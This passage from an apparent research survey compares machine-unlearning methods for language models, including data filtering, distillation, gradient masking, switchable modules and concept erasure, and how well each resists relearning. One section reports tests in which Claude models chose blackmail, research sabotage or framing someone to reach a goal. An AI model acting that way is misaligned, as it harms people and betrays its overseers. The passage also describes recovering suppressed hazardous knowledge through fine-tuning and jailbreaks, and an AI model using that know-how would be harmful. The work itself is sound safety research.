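Neurons rarely serve only one subject. In a Llama model, a neuron that helps recall the name of John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, also helps recall who wrote the fourth Gospel. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neurons behind a group of hazardous facts also contribute to 10% of the retain set, and that disabling them raises the loss on each of those examples by 0.5. The preserve loss then rises by 0.05 on average. A gate that scrambles everything on hazardous text might fire by mistake on 0.2% of the retain set and raise the loss on each of those examples by 5. The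 preserve loss would then rise by only 0.01, because the gate affects so few examples.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) demonstrates the first half of this argument in a small model that outputs whether two features, A and B, are present in its input. The model represents them as opposite directions on one axis, so a linear edit that removes B also removes A. A nonlinear change at the output can suppress the output for B and leave the output for A intact. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) also used small networks, whose weights they could read directly, to study how knowledge can persist after unlearning. Neither kind of network has to recognize a subject in running text, so these results don't show that a language model would learn a gate for the same reason.

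This need not contradict the earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning favors broad changes over gated ones, because Soligo and colleagues trained their broad models without a KL penalty to discourage changes on other subjects. Unlearning also needs a less precise gate if the retain set is general text. Deeb and Roger, for instance, used educational web pages as the retain set for WMDP, and a crude test for hazardous subjects would rarely flag those pages. Peleg and colleagues' RMU model, which broke down on any question with a capitalized "Challenger", seems to have learned an even cruder gate.

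The preserve term can't explain all of this, because when Deeb and Roger ran unlearning without it, retraining could still often recover the facts. On the dates of historical events, they made RMU so aggressive that accuracy on the retain set dropped to 25%, and the model's accuracy on the dates it was supposed to forget was still high after retraining.

The suppress term itself is the likeliest candidate. Gradient ascent measures the probability of an answer and RMU measures activations, so both losses improve as soon as those quantities change, whatever remains in the weights. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) gives some support to this view. It examined blends of a model's original and unlearned weights,

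θ(t) = (1 − t) θ₀ + t θ_u

where t runs from 0 for the original to 1 for the unlearned model. As t rose, the model first stopped reproducing the target text word for word, and its knowledge of the content declined only later, a pattern that the paper describes as "first suppress, then unlearn". A developer who stops training as soon as the outputs look right might stop too early. But a straight line between two sets of weights is not the path that training took, and the RMU runs without much regard for the retain set suggest that more pressure does not always lead to removal.

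In the small model from *Hidden not Deleted*, the preserve term, which trains the outputs that should stay, could even weaken the hidden feature B when B's own output had no loss. How often this happens in large models is unknown.

### When hiding is enough

*The WMDP Benchmark* proposed unlearning for companies that keep their weights private, to be done before they offer a model to the public. It argued that a jailbroken model (one that a user has talked out of refusing) could not help with a weapon if it lacked the knowledge. That argument depends on unlearning actually removing the knowledge, but a more modest case for unlearning does not. Someone who can only send prompts cannot retrain the model or reset its neurons, so a gate that reliably fires on hazardous subjects would protect against that person even if the facts are still in the weights.

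Shankar and colleagues accept this for users without access to the weights, but only "under standard conditions". Deeb and Roger also concede that removal is more than safety strictly requires, but they worry that developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists adversarial prompts. RMU resisted many automated attacks before people broke it with prompts they wrote by hand. The leaks described earlier, which appeared when the questions were changed, are a milder form of the same problem.

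For a company that controls all access to its model, hiding knowledge is useful in roughly the same way as an external classifier. Both block a subject, sometimes when they shouldn't, and someone may find a way around either one.

Hiding knowledge instead of removing it is much harder to justify once users can train the model. A customer of a fine-tuning service might recover hidden facts they don't know by training the model on related facts that are easy to look up. Deeb and Roger tested a similar situation. If the weights are published, no one supervises the training. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) found that most approximate unlearning methods left recoverable information in the network's middle layers, and warns that people redistribute such models on sharing sites, believing they are safe. A developer who plans to publish weights has more reason to keep the knowledge out of them from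 the start, by filtering the training data or distilling the suppressed model into a new one.

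## Methods that make suppression last

The usual objective scores only outputs or activations, so the target can survive in the weights no matter how strong the objective's two terms are. Several methods instead control what the model learns or which weights store it. Another approach teaches a model broad reasons for good behavior, in the hope that they will carry over to cases that training did not include.

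### Never learning the target

If a model never saw a fact, later training has to teach it rather than uncover it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how much protection this gives by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data with and without text about biology that could contribute to weapons.

The full filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for terms from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on hazardous biology. About 92% of the pretraining documents contain too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then checks the rest and removes those it labels hazardous. The classifier needed only 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

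For most of the training data, however, O'Brien and colleagues used the word list alone and dropped every document it flagged, 8.4% of the total. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the filtering catches 98% of hazardous documents with a precision of 44%, so more than half of what it flags is harmless. The filtered models still did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

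O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. The models resisted relearning it for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text did not raise the filtered models' hazardous-biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains adapters to scramble a model's activations on hazardous text.

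Ten thousand steps is not many in absolute terms. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, even though they are only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. On 1,000 questions about hazardous biology, the filtered models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A model that can search the web may find such passages itself. Circuit breaking made models worse at using the passages, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination resisted an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passages.

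Filtering also works better for some targets than others. O'Brien and colleagues discuss other experiments in which models trained on data filtered for toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. If they are right, filtering can replace some unlearning but not refusal training.

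A filter that leaves more hazardous text in the training data has a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on other tests. Guessing gives 25%, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost accuracy.

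Chen and colleagues' results also show that choosing a filter is hard. A large model prompted to recognize harmful text scored best on artificial documents. But when they added it as a second filtering stage, the model trained on the filtered data had slightly more hazardous knowledge than one trained without filtering. They suggest that real pretraining documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

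### Copying only the wanted behavior

Filtering pretraining data can't help a model that has already been trained. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to get similar protection without labeling the whole pretraining dataset. They first asked whether perfect unlearned behavior would be enough to provide that protection.

In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean, and a second, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the KL divergence was close to zero. Its outputs then showed no knowledge of Korean. But when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean text, the bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle. A model with random starting weights, also trained to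 match the oracle's outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle.

A simplified gate shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose an answer's logit includes a term k(1 − g), where k is stored knowledge and g is a gate that equals 1 on all text about the subject. The value of k then has no effect on the outputs, so training a copy of this model to match them leaves k unchanged. A randomly initialized network starts without k and would not learn it from those outputs.

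A developer normally wouldn't have the oracle model used in this experiment. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearning to suppress the target in a teacher model, then trained a randomly initialized student model on the teacher's outputs. For the unlearning step, they tried GradDiff, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens on the forget set. In every case the student resisted relearning better than its teacher, and in some cases nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

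The quality of the teacher's outputs limits how good the student can be. In a test of suppressing multiplication and division while preserving addition and subtraction, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems and only 62% of the addition and subtraction problems. The MaxEnt teacher solved 1.3% and 80% respectively, and its student was more robust. Many of the unlearned models that Shone and Dunlap examined still ranked the right answer first, and a student trained to match a full set of probabilities might learn that ranking too.

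Training a random network from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the damage by training on the undamaged model's outputs. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is the kind of random noise that developers use to start a new network, and α and β are numbers the developer chooses. At α = 0 nothing changes, and at α = β = 1 the old weights are gone. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The shrinking matters more than the noise, since the method still worked with β = 0.

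A larger α slows relearning, but the repair takes longer. For Korean, robustness rose roughly in line with the compute used, and even α = 0.2 helped. For arithmetic, the benefit was substantial only when α was at least 0.55. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% as much compute and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

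The evidence for UNDO is weaker in a realistic model. When Lee and colleagues applied it to Google's Gemma-2-2B and tested the model on the WMDP questions, hazardous knowledge came back more slowly, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods achieved a similar balance between slower relearning and lost ability. The loss may have occurred because they repaired the model with only 0.015% as much text as its original pretraining used. The relearning tests on the smaller language and arithmetic models ran for at most 500 steps, so they don't show whether UNDO's suppression would last as long as that of the filtering in *Deep Ignorance*.

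UNDO is most attractive to developers who already plan to distill a large model into a smaller, cheaper one, because unlearning first takes little extra compute.

### Confining the target to removable weights

A third approach lets the model learn the target but controls which weights learn it. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced masking gradients according to the training example, so that certain data can update only certain parts of the network. After training, the developer can delete the parts that learned the target.

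Shilov and colleagues improved on this with selective gradient masking. In each layer they set aside a few units as removable, and treated the rest as permanent. Which weights take part in a training step depends on the label of the text:

| Training text | Weights used for prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled as the target subject | All | Removable only |
| Confidently labeled as something else | Permanent only | Permanent only |
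| Unlabeled | All | All |

The first rule prevents text labeled as being about the target from changing the permanent weights. The second trains the permanent weights to work without the removable ones, so the model still functions after the developer sets those to zero.

The third rule lets unlabeled text on the target update every weight, but in practice most of what the model learns from that text ends up in the removable weights. Once these weights have specialized in a subject, further text on that subject changes them more than it changes the others, an effect called absorption. Shilov and colleagues measured absorption in a small model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target. When 144 million tokens of Spanish had no label, the permanent weights learned only as much Spanish as they would have from ordinary training on 965,000 tokens, or 0.7%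 of the unlabeled total. If a filter had missed the same text, all of it would have stayed in the training data.

The method also worked on real text. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and removed its knowledge of biology. At the same level of general knowledge, it had less biology knowledge than a model trained without the biology articles, and less than a model trained without articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method made the model slightly worse in general, equivalent to losing about 5% of the training computation.

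A model whose biology knowledge had been suppressed with the unlearning method RMU regained the original level after 50 steps of fine-tuning on a mixture of biology and other text. The model with masked gradients and the one with the stricter filter each took 350 steps, and the one missing only the biology articles took 325. The masked model recovered more slowly partly because its general knowledge was weaker. Its advantage over a filtered model with the same general loss disappeared later in the fine-tuning.

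Roland and colleagues extended the method to several targets at once. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add a small module for each sensitive subject to every feedforward layer. For an input h, the layer's output is

Σ m_i E_i(h)

where E_i is module i and m_i is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core module is always on. The developer can then offer virology to a biosecurity laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. Unlike selective gradient masking, this method, called GRAM, lets some text on a sensitive subject update the core as well, which makes the model better at the subject but separates it less cleanly.

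Roland and colleagues compared models using a compute ratio, the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. A ratio of 1 on virology text means the model predicts it as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and 0.6 means it does only as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. They trained an 800-million-parameter model on general text and four specialized subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Switching its modules on and off closely reproduced five separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training compute.

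Another method matched GRAM in this test. The developer trains the base model on filtered data, puts each sensitive subject into its own LoRA adapter, and removes the adapters that a user should not have. GRAM did better when several subjects were switched on at once. It also did better when half the training data had no labels. In that case, its compute ratio on the switched-off subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. A method that absorbs labeling mistakes can therefore beat filtering when labels are incomplete, though perfect filtering may still be the ideal.

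These results held up well as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the largest size tested so far. Filtered models fell further behind ordinary ones on the missing subjects, and GRAM's results stayed close to theirs. The gap is relative, since larger models still predicted the missing subjects better than smaller ones did. Roland and colleagues also trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

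The durability test for GRAM was much less demanding than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, using about half a million tokens of text on the missing subject, roughly 600 times less. Nobody yet knows whether the separation would survive instruction tuning or RLHF, and Roland and colleagues note that Anthropic has not used GRAM in its production models. Anthropic also warns that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them.

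Masking works best when it starts with an untrained model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous knowledge out of a finished mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. It added new experts to hold that knowledge and later removed them. With gradient masking alone, the remaining model still scored 68.4% on hazardous questions, because masking controls where new learning goes but doesn't remove knowledge already in the old experts. The lowest score required two more mechanisms, one to make the old experts forget and one to steer hazardous text to the new experts.

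### Erasing a concept from finished weights

A developer can look for where the target already is instead of creating a place for it. Single neurons are a poor guide because a neuron that helps with one subject usually helps with others. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by splitting each neuron's contribution into finer parts.

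When neuron i is active, it adds a vector v_i to the model's internal state. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to break activations into recognizable features, rewrites this vector as

v_i ≈ Σ m_f w_f

where w_f is the direction of feature f and m_f is its strength. To find the features for a concept such as Harry Potter, the method, PISCES, checks which tokens each feature makes more or less likely, and a person reviews the resulting list. It then gives those features a negative strength and rebuilds the vector. If a neuron's vector is 4 parts Harry Potter and 3 parts English schools, the edited one might be −5 parts Harry Potter and still 3 parts English schools.

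Rebuilding a vector is never exact, and the errors add up, so PISCES edits only the neurons in which a target feature is strong. The results on Gemma-2-2B are shares of the original model's accuracy:

| Method | Target concept | Related subjects | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 21.8% | 77.2% | 92.3% |
| ELM, another unlearning method | 15.0% | 53.9% | 89.3% |
| PISCES | 14.3% | 84.1% | 97.2% |

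PISCES removed slightly more of the target than ELM and did far less damage to related subjects. After relearning, accuracy on the target returned to 79.4% of its original level for RMU and 85.4% for ELM. Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that PISCES was 28% to 38% more robust than existing methods.

That is an improvement, but it probably falls short of complete removal. The method edits only feedforward layers, and it can find only what the autoencoder has separated into a clear feature. Setting a feature to a negative value also does more than delete it. The edited neuron now counteracts the concept, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from suppression rather than removal.

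*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) tries to make relearning harder by pushing the inputs of selected units into a range where the activation function is almost flat, so very little gradient passes through them.

### Teaching reasons instead of a narrow rule

None of these methods suits a target such as "don't blackmail people", which depends on what a model is inclined to do with its knowledge. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers placed older Claude models in fictional dilemmas where an unethical act, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime, would help them achieve a goal. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

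Kutasov and colleagues had Claude generate tens of thousands of similar dilemmas, then trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant behaved well. After 30 million tokens, the rate had fallen only to 15%. One likely reason is that Claude already behaved well in most of these cases, so its good answers had a low loss and training on them changed it little.

They then generated new answers with an added instruction to think carefully about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The model's actions in the data were just as good as before, but the answers now included explanations for them. The rate fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with 85 million tokens.

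Separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations, found no matching improvement. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky to train on cases like the test, because this makes the test less able to detect misbehavior without making the model behave much better in general. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had been trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

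A very different dataset worked better. In it, a user faces the ethical dilemma and Claude advises them, so the model never has to choose whether to do something wrong itself. Training on 3 million tokens of these conversations improved test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of dilemmas the model faced itself, and it gave the best overall result on the audits.

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude wrote a first answer and revised it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without the revision, the misbehavior rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of giving better answers. The dilemma experiment is cleaner evidence for the effect of reasons, because both versions required good behavior.

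Kutasov and colleagues also trained the model on articles about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. None of these documents were aimed at the test, but the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Varied training data helped even when the variety seemed irrelevant. The model improved faster on the dilemmas when its safety training included descriptions of tools it never needed.

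Other work also suggests that such documents affect what a model learns later. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the models' intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could generalize to different values depending on the documents. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added text about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data, and the benefit lasted through both fine-tuning and DPO. Most of the benefit came from changes to the last 10% of pretraining, so a developer would not have to repeat the whole run.

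The evidence on durability is more limited than it is for filtering. The gains from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models kept improving. But Kutasov and colleagues chose training tasks that reward harmless behavior, which should reinforce those gains. They did not test training that works against the gains, and they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating.

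### Access, cost and durability

The relearning tests used different models, data and amounts of training, so their step counts do not give a fair ranking of the methods.

| Method | What the developer needs | Cost | Evidence that it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Control of pretraining and a way to identify the target | Under 1% extra computation, but a new model for each version | Resisted 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens of fine-tuning on the target |
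| Distillation after unlearning (UNDO) | The weights, a forget set and plenty of unlabeled text | 60% to 80% of retraining at the strongest setting | Matched filtering in small models over 500 steps; less clear advantage in Gemma-2-2B |
| Selective gradient masking | Control of pretraining and labels for some of the data | About 5% of training computation | Took 350 steps to relearn biology, against 50 for RMU |
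| Switchable modules (GRAM) | Control of pretraining and labels for some of the data | One training run for many versions | Close to filtering after fine-tuning on half a million tokens |
| Concept erasure (PISCES) | The weights and a sparse autoencoder for the model | No retraining, but a person must review the features | 28% to 38% more robust to relearning than existing methods |
| Training on reasons | The ability to fine-tune, and a capable model to write the data | 3 million tokens of advice, or larger sets of documents | Gains from documents lasted through reinforcement learning that also rewarded harmless behavior |
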